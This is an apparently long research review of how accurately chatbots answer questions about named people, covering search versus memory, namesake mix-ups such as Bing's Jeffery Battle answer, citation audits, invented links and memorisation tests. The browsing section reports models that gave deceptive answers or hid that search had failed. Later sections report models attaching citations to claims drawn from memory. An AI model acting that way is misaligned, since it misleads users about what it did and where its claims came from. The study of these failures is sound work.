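OpenAI's later system cards concentrate on real conversations, which makes it harder to find comparisons of answers about people from memory and with search. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) tested GPT-5.2 on prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic and used a language model with web access to look for errors in the answers. With browsing enabled, GPT-5.2 Thinking made errors in under 1% of its claims in each of five fields, none of them specifically about people: business research, tax and finance, law, academic essays, and news.

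Even when few claims are wrong, a fair number of answers can contain errors. The news site Aigazine reports that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. A biography makes many claims, so the rate per response is closer to what its subject would care about.

Rates from different cards don't compare well either. Aigazine reports that GPT-5 Thinking got 1.1% of claims wrong on the newer test, while OpenAI's earlier chart put its error rate at 4.5%. The prompts, the grading and possibly the version of the model had changed. For GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI published only improvements over the previous model, which don't show whether answers were more accurate with the web or from memory. VentureBeat reported that on questions in fields such as medicine and law, errors fell by 26.8% with the web and by 19.7% from memory.

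In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a different test, using conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. OpenAI measured whether Astra made any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that these cases are unusually difficult and that the rates don't apply to ordinary use. The card's section on hallucinations doesn't include a PersonQA result or compare results with browsing on and off. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

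The most direct comparison on named people still comes from o3, a model from early 2025. Newer models are more accurate overall, but we don't know how much search changes their accuracy on questions about people, compared with answering from memory.

### What search does in ordinary conversations

Amani and colleagues, who counted how often different models choose to search, also measured whether searching improved the answers. They recruited chatbot users online, asked them to request their data under European privacy law, and collected what the users agreed to donate. This gave them 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. About 84% of the conversations were with ChatGPT.

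The chatbots searched in about 6% of the exchanges, although the share has been rising. Many exchanges, such as a request to shorten an email, don't require outside facts. When ChatGPT searched, it retrieved an average of about 43 pages per prompt and cited about four. Grok cited under 2% of the pages it found, and DeepSeek cited about 34%. The cited pages tended to come from more popular websites than the retrieved pages overall. That may be sensible for news, but it is a disadvantage for a person whose only reliable profile is in a trade magazine.

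For a controlled comparison, the team sent 1,000 opening messages from the ChatGPT conversations to four models through the developers' programming interfaces (APIs). Half of the messages had originally led to a search. The models could search but didn't have to. The team then switched search off and repeated the prompts that had led to a search. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated each answer's factuality on a five-point scale.

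| Model | Prompts searched | Factuality with search | Same prompts, search off | Prompts it chose not to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |

Search helped three models by half a point or more. It slightly lowered Claude's factuality, though its answers became more complete. One possible reason is that GPT-5.3-chat searched only when it was likely to need help, whereas Claude searched for most prompts, including many it could have answered from memory. Each model chose which prompts to search for, so the table can't show which model is the most accurate.

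All four models scored highest on the prompts they chose to answer without searching. Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at judging when memory is enough, and that search doesn't fully make up for missing knowledge. The prompts that led to a search were probably harder, so the lower scores don't mean that searching made the answers worse.

The scoring is fairly rough. Three people rated 30 of the answers, and the judge model's factuality rating was within one point of their median only 67% of the time, while the human raters were within a point of one another in 83% to 87% of cases. Claude's loss of 0.12 points is statistically significant, but the significance test accounts for chance differences between prompts, not for errors in the judge's ratings. GPT-5.3-chat's gain of 0.69 points is harder to attribute to such errors.

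The team also split the answers that followed a search into single claims and looked for each claim in the pages the chatbot had retrieved. They found no support in any of those pages, cited or not, for upwards of 15% to 20% of the claims. These claims probably came from the model's memory, and they were less accurate. In ChatGPT's conversations, factuality averaged 3.47 out of five for claims supported by the adjacent citation, 3.33 for claims supported by a retrieved but uncited page, and 2.84 for claims supported by nothing retrieved. The other three chatbots showed the same drop, which was largest for Grok, from 4.40 to 3.40, and smallest for DeepSeek, from 4.17 to 3.92.

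Part of the drop may come from the method. GPT-4o-mini rated the claims using web search, which makes it easier to confirm a claim that a web page already supports. A true but obscure claim could get a low rating because the search found nothing. Even so, these figures support one part of the case for requiring sources, since the claims without any retrieved support were the least reliable.

How far this applies to people is uncertain. Before replaying the 1,000 prompts, Amani and colleagues excluded conversations that contained names, contact details or other personal information, then checked the remaining prompts by hand. This protected the donors, but it means the replay can't show whether search improves answers about named individuals. PersonQA covers people but uses questions with known answers, whereas the replay used real questions without personal information.

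### People with little written about them

Several studies have found that models answering from memory are less accurate about little-known people. *ADAM* (2025), a test of biographical knowledge and reasoning, groups its subjects by how well known they are. From memory, GPT-4 got about 65% right for the least known and over 90% for the best known. Qwen2.5-7b, a small open model, got just over 20% for the least known and 50% to 60% for the best known. Retrieval raised most of the commercial models' scores above 95% and narrowed, but did not close, the gap between famous and obscure people.

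Models also invent names when asked who wrote an academic paper. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) found that they did this more often for papers with few citations, and the pattern held across models and disciplines. An invented authorship may be harmless, or it may credit a real researcher with a paper they never wrote.

Errors about obscure subjects also differ in kind from errors about famous ones. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted a small model's answers about people and other subjects into correct answers, errors based on something the model had learned about the subject, and errors with no such basis. The model was LLaMA-3-8B. For the least popular subjects, 94% of answers were errors without a basis and only 5% were correct. For the most popular, 52% were correct, 34% were errors without a basis, and 14% were errors based on real associations. Fame therefore reduces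 errors overall but makes plausible mistakes that resemble recalled facts more common. An example would be naming the wrong former ministry for a minister.

One recent result suggests that models are not always less accurate about obscure entities. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured what share of a model's statements about an entity were true (precision) and what share of the known facts it stated (recall). As entities became better known, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 34% to 47%, but its precision fell from 69% to 62%. DeepSeek V3.2 improved on both measures. The entities were again of all kinds, and the paper measured popularity by the number of entries in the database Wikidata. GPT-5.4 may be more selective about which facts it states when it has little information, so that obscurity makes its answers shorter instead of less accurate. That would help private individuals, but it depends on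 the model, and even at 69% precision, nearly a third of the statements are false.

Search has trouble with the same people, even when a good page about them exists, because search tools tend to return pages about more famous people. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (Chen, Gudipati and colleagues, 2021) tested programs that fetch documents for a model, using questions about people and things that share a name. The programs were twice as likely to fetch the wrong documents when the question was about the less popular one. Those programs are old, and current search tools may do better, but a search for Haldwick still has to find one trade magazine among thousands of pages about a swimmer.

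### What declining to answer costs

A model can lower its error rate just by declining more questions, but it then also declines some it would have answered correctly. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on the SimpleQA benchmark. o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong.

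Caution seems to have a bigger downside on PersonQA. From memory, o1 left 29 more questions unanswered per hundred than o3. It gave 17 fewer wrong answers, but also 12 fewer correct ones. Some of that difference may come from the information each model learned in training rather than how readily it guesses. Still, a rule about people would involve a similar tradeoff. A user doing a quiz may not think it worth losing 12 correct birthplaces to avoid 17 wrong ones, but if the answers were about criminal records, the people described would think it worthwhile.

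Some developers still favour having models answer when unsure. On AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge across many fields, GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly, the highest accuracy recorded on the test at the time. But of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it guessed on 86% instead of declining, according to a newsletter by karozieminski. So it got about 37% of all the questions wrong and declined about 6%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest error rate, 12.1%, on a test of facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, partly because it tended to answer that it was unsure.

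With browsing on, o3 left only about 1% of PersonQA questions unanswered and got far fewer wrong than it did without browsing, so a chatbot that searches before declining can still answer most questions, provided that a relevant page exists. When the search fails, the answer should disclose that. OpenAI tested this by breaking the browsing tool so that every call returned an error. GPT-5.2 Thinking gave deceptive answers in 9.1% of cases, about the same as the model before it. In a similar test for the GPT-6 Astra card, GPT-5.6 Sol was more than ten times as likely as Astra to leave out that search was unavailable.

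A search for a private individual can return pages about somebody else without the error message that a broken tool would give.

### How accurate pages produce a false answer

Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator who calls himself The Aerospace Professor, filed a lawsuit in Maryland in July 2023 complaining that Microsoft's Bing had presented him and Jeffrey Leon Battle, a convicted terrorist, as one person. The two men's first names are spelled differently.

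*Defamation in the AI Era*, a memorandum by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, quotes the answer. The answer introduced The Aerospace Professor and then continued, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". It listed the crimes as seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States, and added that Battle had received another two years for refusing to testify before a grand jury.

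This is a namesake error, which attributes to one person facts that belong to another with the same or a similar name. Microsoft has not explained how Bing produced this answer, but a search-based chatbot can arrive at one like it in a few ordinary steps:

1. The user enters a name. The search tool looks for pages that match it and, because people often misspell names, also returns pages with a similar spelling.
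2. The results include a professional profile of the educator and reports about the convict. Each page is accurate about its own subject, but no page explains that the other man exists.
3. The model has to decide which pages belong together. The occupations and life histories suggest two people, but the name suggests one, and the question was about one.
4. The model writes a single summary. It uses the full name for the educator and then only "Battle" for the prisoner, so the same word now appears to refer to one man throughout.

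One page supports the claim that the educator teaches about aerospace, and another supports the claim that the convict went to prison. The answer states that the educator teaches about aerospace and went to prison. This follows from the pages only if the two men are the same person, and no page supports that.

The answer never states this premise in a sentence of its own. A reader who opens a link beside the sentence about prison finds a report that a man named Battle did go to prison, so the citation seems to support the sentence. Software that checks one sentence at a time can make the same mistake. To catch it, a checker has to check whether all the sources are about the same person, not only whether each one supports the sentence next to it.

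The word "however" made the error worse by implying a contrast within one life, that of a respected teacher with a terrible past. The contrast should have been a warning that the facts might be about two people. The AI system also removed a clue by combining the facts in one paragraph. In the Technology Policy Institute podcast *Large Libel Models*, Eugene Volokh pointed out that an ordinary Google search might have shown separate stories about Jeffery and Jeffrey. The user might then have realised that they were different men.

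Battle sued for $25 million, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. In October 2024 the court sent the dispute to arbitration, so it may never produce a published ruling. Haynes Boone also describes a hypothetical case in which an AI system tells a reporter that a college football player had been arrested and accused of cheating, when the record belongs to another player whose name is spelled the same way, so checking the spelling would not prevent the error.

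### How well systems tell namesakes apart

Language models have often failed to keep namesakes separate even when given the right documents. In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) used Wikipedia's disambiguation pages to collect documents about different people and things with the same name. They asked models questions such as where Michael Jordan was educated. A complete answer would distinguish the Michael Jordans in the documents and say where each was educated. The models of the time often did not make clear which one they meant, or merged facts about several.

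*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) shows that a model can write a biography full of true claims about different people who share a name. Its dataset contains 500 names, each shared by an average of 4.6 Wikipedia articles. Tests like FActScore can give such a biography an excellent score if they check each claim separately and accept support from any article under the right name.

No model, however capable, can settle who someone is from a name alone. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested this with historical people from the Mongol world, whose names appear in sources in several writing systems. In five cases, two different people had exactly the same name, and none of the five models tested got any of these cases right when given only the names. Better spelling rules or transliteration could not have helped, because the names were identical. In one typical case, the sources gave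 incompatible dates, family ties and political settings, and this kind of evidence can separate two people.

A chatbot could look for such evidence before it writes. For Battle, the conflict between a teaching career and a long prison sentence would have been reason enough to check the dates. Checking is much easier when the user gives an employer, a town or an approximate age. Amani and colleagues found that chatbots' search queries usually grow more specific with each round, adding dates, places and names. These details can separate namesakes if they come from the user or a page about the right person, but if they come from a page about the wrong person, each round makes the mistake harder to notice.

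The system can also ask the user which person they mean. *mimeo* (2026) describes a program that gathers a well-known expert's public work so that an AI agent can use it. Before collecting anything, the program runs one web search and has a model judge whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, the user picks the right person from a list, or the program stops if no user is present. An extra search and a question would take little effort and could prevent an answer like Bing's.

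This precaution works when the search results include both people who share the name. If a search for Nora Haldwick returns only the swimmer, nothing in the results will prompt the program to ask which Nora Haldwick is meant.

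## Whether cited sources support the claims attached to them

The links chatbots put beside claims usually open and lead to a page on the right subject, but it is much less certain that the page supports the claim. In the main tests from 2025 and 2026, between about a quarter and about four-fifths of citations supported their claims, depending on the system and on how strictly the researchers counted. Nearly all of these tests used general research questions, so they are only indirect evidence about answers on named people.

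### Two ways to count support

Suppose a chatbot makes eight claims about Nora Haldwick, the fictional harbour engineer. Six of the claims carry one citation each and two carry none. Someone opens the six pages and finds that four of them state or imply the claim beside them. Researchers would score this answer in two ways:

citation precision = supporting citations ÷ all citations = 4 ÷ 6 = 67%

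citation recall = claims with a supporting citation ÷ all claims = 4 ÷ 8 = 50%

Readers can use precision, which some studies call citation accuracy, to judge how far to trust a link, and recall to judge how much of the answer the links can confirm. A rule that every claim about a person needs a source in effect requires 100% recall.

A chatbot can improve these numbers without adding any information about Haldwick. If it deletes the two bad citations, precision rises to 100% and recall stays at 50%. If it deletes the four claims that lack support, both rise to 100% and the answer is half as long. Neither number measures truth, since an uncited claim may be correct and a cited page may be out of date. Both also count all claims equally, so an unsupported claim that Haldwick likes sailing lowers the score as much as an unsupported claim that the port dismissed her for theft.

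### What the audits found

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to nine public systems and reported the results as of 27 August 2025. Some were ordinary chatbots with search, and others were "deep research" modes, in which a chatbot runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. Of the questions, 168 concerned public debates, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

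The researchers had software split each answer into statements and build two grids, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. The first grid marks which sources each statement cites, and the second marks which sources support it, cited or not. Citation accuracy is the share of marks in the first grid that also appear in the second, while citation thoroughness is the share of marks in the second that also appear in the first. If the port's staff page and a trade magazine both give Haldwick's job title and the answer cites only the magazine, its accuracy is 100% and its thoroughness is 50%.

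| System | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| YouChat, deep research | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini, deep research | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5, web search | 31.4% | 17.9% | 58.9% |

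The other three systems, You.com, Bing's chatbot and Perplexity in their ordinary search modes, had citation accuracy between 40% and 68%. GPT-5 came first in the table in one mode and last in another, so a reader can't infer a citation's quality from the model's name.

These figures are rough. A language model made the around 80,000 judgments in the second grid, and on a sample of 100 its judgments correlated only moderately with human annotators' (0.62, where 1 would be perfect). The paper gives Gemini's accuracy as 50.3% in its table and 40.3% in its text. Perplexity's numbers are hard to reconcile. Its deep research reports contained about six citations on average, and three or four of them supported their statements, yet almost none of its relevant statements had any support. Both can be true only if nearly all the supporting citations belonged to statements that the audit classed as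 irrelevant.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) compared more models and separated the ways a citation can go wrong. Fourteen models researched a set of 130 questions and wrote cited reports. Software then checked whether each link opened, and a language model judged whether the page was about the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the claim's specific facts.

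| Model | Link opens | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
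| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Every model did worse on the last test than on the other two. Newer models were not reliably better, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored far below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2. The three open models at or near the bottom of the relevance column (Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B) produced a usable cited report for only 17% to 40% of the questions, so their percentages are based on fewer reports.

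A claim could be true even if its citation failed the last test. The judging model failed a citation if the page contradicted the facts, omitted them or left them uncertain. When a passage had a single link at the end, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, even though the page might support only the last one. For the relevance test, the software cut each page to 5,000 characters, or under a thousand words. If the factual test used the same cut, it would have missed anything further down a long page.

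Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls (such as a search or opening a page) two of the models could make. With a limit of two, 78.6% of GPT-5.4's citations supported their facts, compared with 45.9% at a limit of ten and 16.7% at 150. Claude Opus 4.6 declined more slowly, from 80.0% to 57.9%. The average fall was 42 percentage points, even though links kept opening and pages stayed relevant over 92% of the time. The researchers suspect that models lose track of which page contained which fact when they combine many pages. Longer research may also lead a model to write more detailed claims, which are harder to support, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. A report on a minister could easily draw on a hundred pages. There are only a handful of pages about Haldwick, but an agent with calls left may go on to collect pages about the swimmer.

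Google's AI Overviews can also be correct without being fully supported by the pages they cite. The AI startup Oumi reported that about nine in ten were correct, a finding that is disputed, and that about half contained facts the cited sources did not support. According to The Decoder, accuracy improved when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

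These audits all relied at least partly on software to judge support, but professional journalists did the judging for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, an October 2025 study by European and other public broadcasters. They assessed more than 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. DW, a German broadcaster that took part, reported that 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major factual errors. News is closer to the subject of named people than calculus or energy policy is, but the published rates don't separate out answers about individuals.

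### Dead pages and invented ones

Some citations give web addresses that don't work. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, University of Pennsylvania, April 2026) is the largest study of this problem. It covers about 23,000 addresses that ten models cited in research reports and another 168,021 that three newer models cited when answering questions in 32 academic and professional fields. When an address failed, the researchers looked it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy showed that the page had once existed, and if there was no copy, it probably never had.

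Across the ten models, between 5% and 18% of the addresses failed, and between 3% and 13% had no archived copy. The Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models invented the fewest, at about 3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in deep research mode invented the most. OpenAI's deep research mode had a high failure rate of 10.1%, but about two-thirds of its dead pages had once existed. For four of OpenAI's simpler search models, from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, none of the failed addresses had an archived copy, which suggests that the models made them up. Among the three newer models, the failure rate was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

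A person who wants a false claim corrected can try to contact the publisher of a dead page, but an invented page never had a publisher. The archive is less reliable for checking pages about obscure people, however, because it missed much of the web. If the port deleted a staff page that listed Haldwick and the archive had no copy, the study's method might count the page as invented.

This failure is also the easiest to repair. Rao and colleagues let three models correct their own answers using a small program that tests links and searches the archive. The share of addresses that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program's results were inconclusive for 10% to 20% of addresses, usually because a site blocked automated visitors or charged for access, but most of those pages existed. A weaker model,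 GPT-5 nano, used the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had already rejected.

### Real pages that don't support the claim

More often, the page is real but doesn't contain the claim, as happened in the Munich case over Google's AI Overviews.

Overstatement is harder to detect, because the claim closely resembles the source. Suppose a newspaper reports that auditors interviewed Haldwick, along with everyone else in her department, about missing money. A chatbot writes that auditors investigated Haldwick over missing money and cites the newspaper. A hurried reader who opens the link will find Haldwick, the auditors and the money, and may miss the difference. Even careful reviewers disagree about such cases. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that a human annotator had accepted as supported, apparently because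 the model applied a stricter standard for overstatement. These differences matter more when a claim is about someone's honesty, because they can decide whether it is defamatory.

### Claims from memory with a page attached

A chatbot may also write a claim from memory, as Amani and colleagues' results suggest, and then attach a page that looks suitable. Readers can't see where a sentence came from, so researchers have to design tests that reveal it.

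In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether a model took its answers from retrieved passages or from memory. They gave the model a question and five passages and recorded its answer. Then they picked a fact that appeared in both the answer and the passages, usually a date, replaced it with a false one everywhere in the passages, and asked again. The model had used the passages if it reported the false version, and its memory if it repeated the original.

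A November 2026 study covered five sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 and one version of Llama 3.1. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory, and within the Qwen family the share generally rose with model size. For the largest Qwen model, the share was 8.5% when the researchers moved the date by a few years and 17.6% when they moved it by more than a century, presumably because an absurd date is easier to reject. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages, so the presence of a citation didn't indicate where a claim had come from.

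In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave both the date in the passage and the date from its memory, with a warning that the source seemed wrong. Such an answer about a real person would be more helpful to readers because it shows the sourced date and the doubt about it.

A model can also cite the wrong page when the right one is available. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked a model who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of an unrelated Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

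In the September 2026 experiments, the basic model moved its citation to the altered passage for 14% to 15% of claims in two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9% in a third, and 3% in a set based on other web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better overall. That makes sense, because the reward doesn't depend on which page the model cites. All four models were small, with about seven billion weights, and larger commercial models may behave differently.

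van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the inside of a model as it decided whether to add a citation. They found that the decision relied heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the passage and the answer mention the same entity. Such a cue is particularly unsuitable for people. A page about the swimmer Nora Haldwick mentions the right name many times, and would attract a citation for a claim about the engineer.

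### When the supplied text is silent

Commercial models seem to handle contradictions better than the small ones that Abbas and colleagues tested. In Wang and Song's October 2026 test with celebrities' names, all three commercial models followed the text when it contradicted their memory, and only GPT-5.6 Luna filled in missing facts from memory. The test didn't involve citations, but a search-based chatbot is in the same position whenever it reads a page that leaves something out. If it adds a fact from memory and cites the page, the page won't support the claim, even if the fact is true.

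GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the occupation in 31% of cases for people the public looks up steadily, compared with 7% for people who attracted attention for a single month. Sharing only a first name or surname with a celebrity had no effect, and a nearly identical spelling had an effect about 1% of the time. This kind of error therefore arises for an obscure person mainly when a famous person has exactly the same name.

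Demanding accuracy made the problem worse. When the researchers warned the model that experts would check its labels and that inaccurate annotators would lose their place in the project, the rate for occupations rose from 17% to 26%. The model's memories of celebrities were nearly always right, so demanding correct answers encouraged it to use them. A developer who wants a chatbot to keep to its sources has to ask for that specifically.

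A model's memory can also affect its judgment without adding any fact. Wang and Song gave the models notes about job applicants that mentioned only hobbies and asked for a leadership rating from 1 to 10. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had never filled in a missing occupation, rated applicants 0.28 points higher when they had a celebrity's name. GPT-5.6 Luna rated them 0.22 points higher, though that result was weaker in the names the researchers had held back for confirmation. A chatbot could cite such a note accurately and still give an assessment influenced by the fame of someone with the same name.

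### Where mistakes enter a long report

Deep research systems pass information through several steps, and a fact can lose its source at any of them. A typical system has a searcher that condenses web pages, a researcher that turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator that assembles the notes into a report. Each is a language model with its own instructions. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared each part's output with its input and traced unsupported sentences in the final report back to the step where they began.

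They sorted the mistakes into four types. A part may produce text that its input doesn't support, rely on input that had no citation, leave out the citation, or cite only some of the sources the sentence needs. For Haldwick, the first mistake would be inventing a degree. The last would be taking her job from one page and her age from another, but citing only the page that gives her job.

The August 2026 study tested three leading open-source systems on 20 research tasks. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report began with the orchestrator. The researcher made mistakes more than twice as often, but much of what it wrote never reached the report. About 31% of AI-Q's final errors were inventions, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. TrajectoryKit ran on a much smaller model, and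 95% of its errors were inventions. It often cited a source for a precise statistic that the source did not contain.

AI-Q's searcher made a mistake in 3.8% of cases when it copied a snippet from a single page, compared with 62.0% when it summarised all the pages for a query. Confusing two people with the same name also requires a chatbot to combine pages, so keeping the pages separate for longer could reduce both kinds of mistake.

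Hirsch and colleagues tested two simple changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. One gave the orchestrator the original snippets instead of the researcher's notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. Either change raised recall, the share of claims needing support that had it, from about 65% to about 70%. Precision, the share of links that supported their claims, rose from 88% to 94% with the snippets and to 91% with the instruction. The reports were no worse in quality. The gain in recall is hardly larger than the statistical uncertainty in so small a test. Measuring only precision would have missed that, before the changes, about a third of the claims that needed support didn't have it.

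### Catching an unsupported citation

A bad citation can make a false claim more convincing, but supporters of a source requirement can reply that it is at least detectable. If a chatbot cites the port's staff page for the claim that the port dismissed Haldwick, anyone who opens the page can see that it doesn't mention a dismissal. Many readers may never open it, but software could check every cited page before the answer appears.

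An automatic checker splits the answer into claims, fetches the page cited for each one, and uses a language model to judge whether the page supports the claim. If it doesn't, the system can delete the claim, rewrite it, look for a better source or show a warning. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, measured how well eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI make this judgment. They wrote one long report on 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes, and planted errors in about 60% of its claims. One altered claim described the Taylor series, a tool in calculus, as a finite sum, but cited a textbook page that describes it as infinite. A checker should judge that page relevant to the claim but not supportive of it. Human reviewers checked the reference verdicts for all 624 pairs of claims and citations and corrected any that were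 wrong.

The models in this July 2026 test rarely accepted a planted error. They rejected nearly 100% of claims that reversed the meaning of the source, and about 86% of the subtlest changes, such as crediting something to the wrong person. Their main fault was rejecting good citations, which they did 18% to 47% of the time. A model's price did not predict its accuracy.

Suppose 60 of 100 citations are good. A checker that rejects 18% of good citations and catches 86% of bad ones would pass about 49 good citations and 6 bad ones. The share of good citations would rise from 60% to about 89%, but 11 supported claims would be lost. A checker at the strict end, which rejects 47% of good citations, would lose 28. A developer could accept that loss for accusations, which can do the most harm to the person described, and use a more lenient checker for job titles and birthplaces.

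Overly strict checkers also affect the audits, which used similar software. A checker that rejected 18% of good citations and accepted no bad ones would turn a true support rate of 58% into a measured rate of 48%, close to the rate Onweller and colleagues reported for GPT-5.4. The real support rates may therefore be somewhat higher than those in the tables. How much higher is unclear, because Leung and colleagues used a single report in which only 18% of the citations were sound, and a checker may behave differently on ordinary answers.

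How often an automatic checker agrees with people depends on how fine a distinction it has to make. Hirsch and colleagues found that their checker's verdicts matched those of human annotators 76% of the time. In *GANDR* (2026), a study of legal answers, a checker that chose among four verdicts matched humans only 45.8% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 88.5% of the time. The checker and the humans often agreed that a claim lacked proper support but disagreed about what was wrong with it. That level of agreement would be enough to withhold a claim about a person, but not to decide automatically whether to correct the claim or replace the link.

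Software can partly test whether a cited claim came from the source or from the model's memory. Wang and Song ran each text through the model twice, once with the name and once with a placeholder, and used the second answer whenever the two differed. For GPT-5.6 Luna, this raised accuracy from 96.5% to 99.9%, with almost no false alarms. A chatbot could do the same with the pages it retrieves, since a fact that disappears when the name is removed probably came from memory. Abbas and colleagues tried an older kind of checker, a small program trained to judge whether one text follows from another. It was no better than chance at identifying claims from memory, even though the researchers had edited the passages to contradict those claims.

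This evidence doesn't cover pages about namesakes. Leung and colleagues planted 19 kinds of error, including claims that named the wrong person, but they did not include a page about a different person with the same name. Their results therefore don't show whether a checker would catch an answer like Bing's about Jeffery Battle.

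## Removing a person's data from a model's weights

Checking a chatbot's citations affects what readers see but not the model's weights. Developers can also change the weights so that the model stops producing facts about a person. Some of these methods work well against direct questions, but in tests from 2026, more determined attempts recovered many of the facts. The changes also often made the models worse at answering questions about other people.

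### Finding out what a model has memorised

Suppose Nora Haldwick, the fictional harbour engineer, asks a developer to delete what its model has memorised about her. Neither of them has a list of what that includes. Asking the chatbot is unreliable, because it may produce false details or omit memorised ones that a different question would bring out.

WikiMem, which Staufer published in July 2025, uses the model's probabilities instead of its answers. It contains over 5,000 test sentences covering 243 properties of people, from occupation to blood type and criminal convictions. To test whether a model has memorised Haldwick's job, the procedure takes a sentence such as "Nora Haldwick's occupation is engineer" and makes 100 false versions with other occupations. It then calculates each version's negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model assigns the sentence a higher probability.

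Ranking the sentences by that number alone would be misleading. A model may favour "nurse" because many women are nurses, or guess a nationality from the sound of a surname. The procedure therefore repeats each sentence with garbled versions of the name, such as "Aron Wickhald". At the setting Staufer used, the score for each candidate comes down to

score = average negative log-likelihood with garbled names − negative log-likelihood with the real name

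Suppose "nurse" gets 8 with Haldwick's real name and 9 with the garbled ones, while "engineer" gets 9 and 14. Lower numbers mean higher probability, so the model gives "nurse" a slightly higher probability than "engineer" for Haldwick, but it would do the same for anyone with a similar name. The score is how much lower the number is with the real name, which is 5 for "engineer" and 1 for "nurse". If "engineer" also outscores the other 99 false occupations, the model counts as having memorised the fact.

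Staufer tested 15 open models, with 410 million to 70 billion weights, on 200 people from the database Wikidata, half with a large presence on the web and half with a small one. The test covered occupation, language, birthplace, gender and citizenship, each in eleven wordings. Under a strict count, a fact was memorised only if the true value came first in every wording. By that measure, LLaMA 3.1-8B had memorised 38.8% of the facts about the well-known people and 22.4% of those about the others. Mistral-Small-24B, a larger model, had memorised only 6.9% of the facts about the lesser-known people, and none about 46 of those 100 people.

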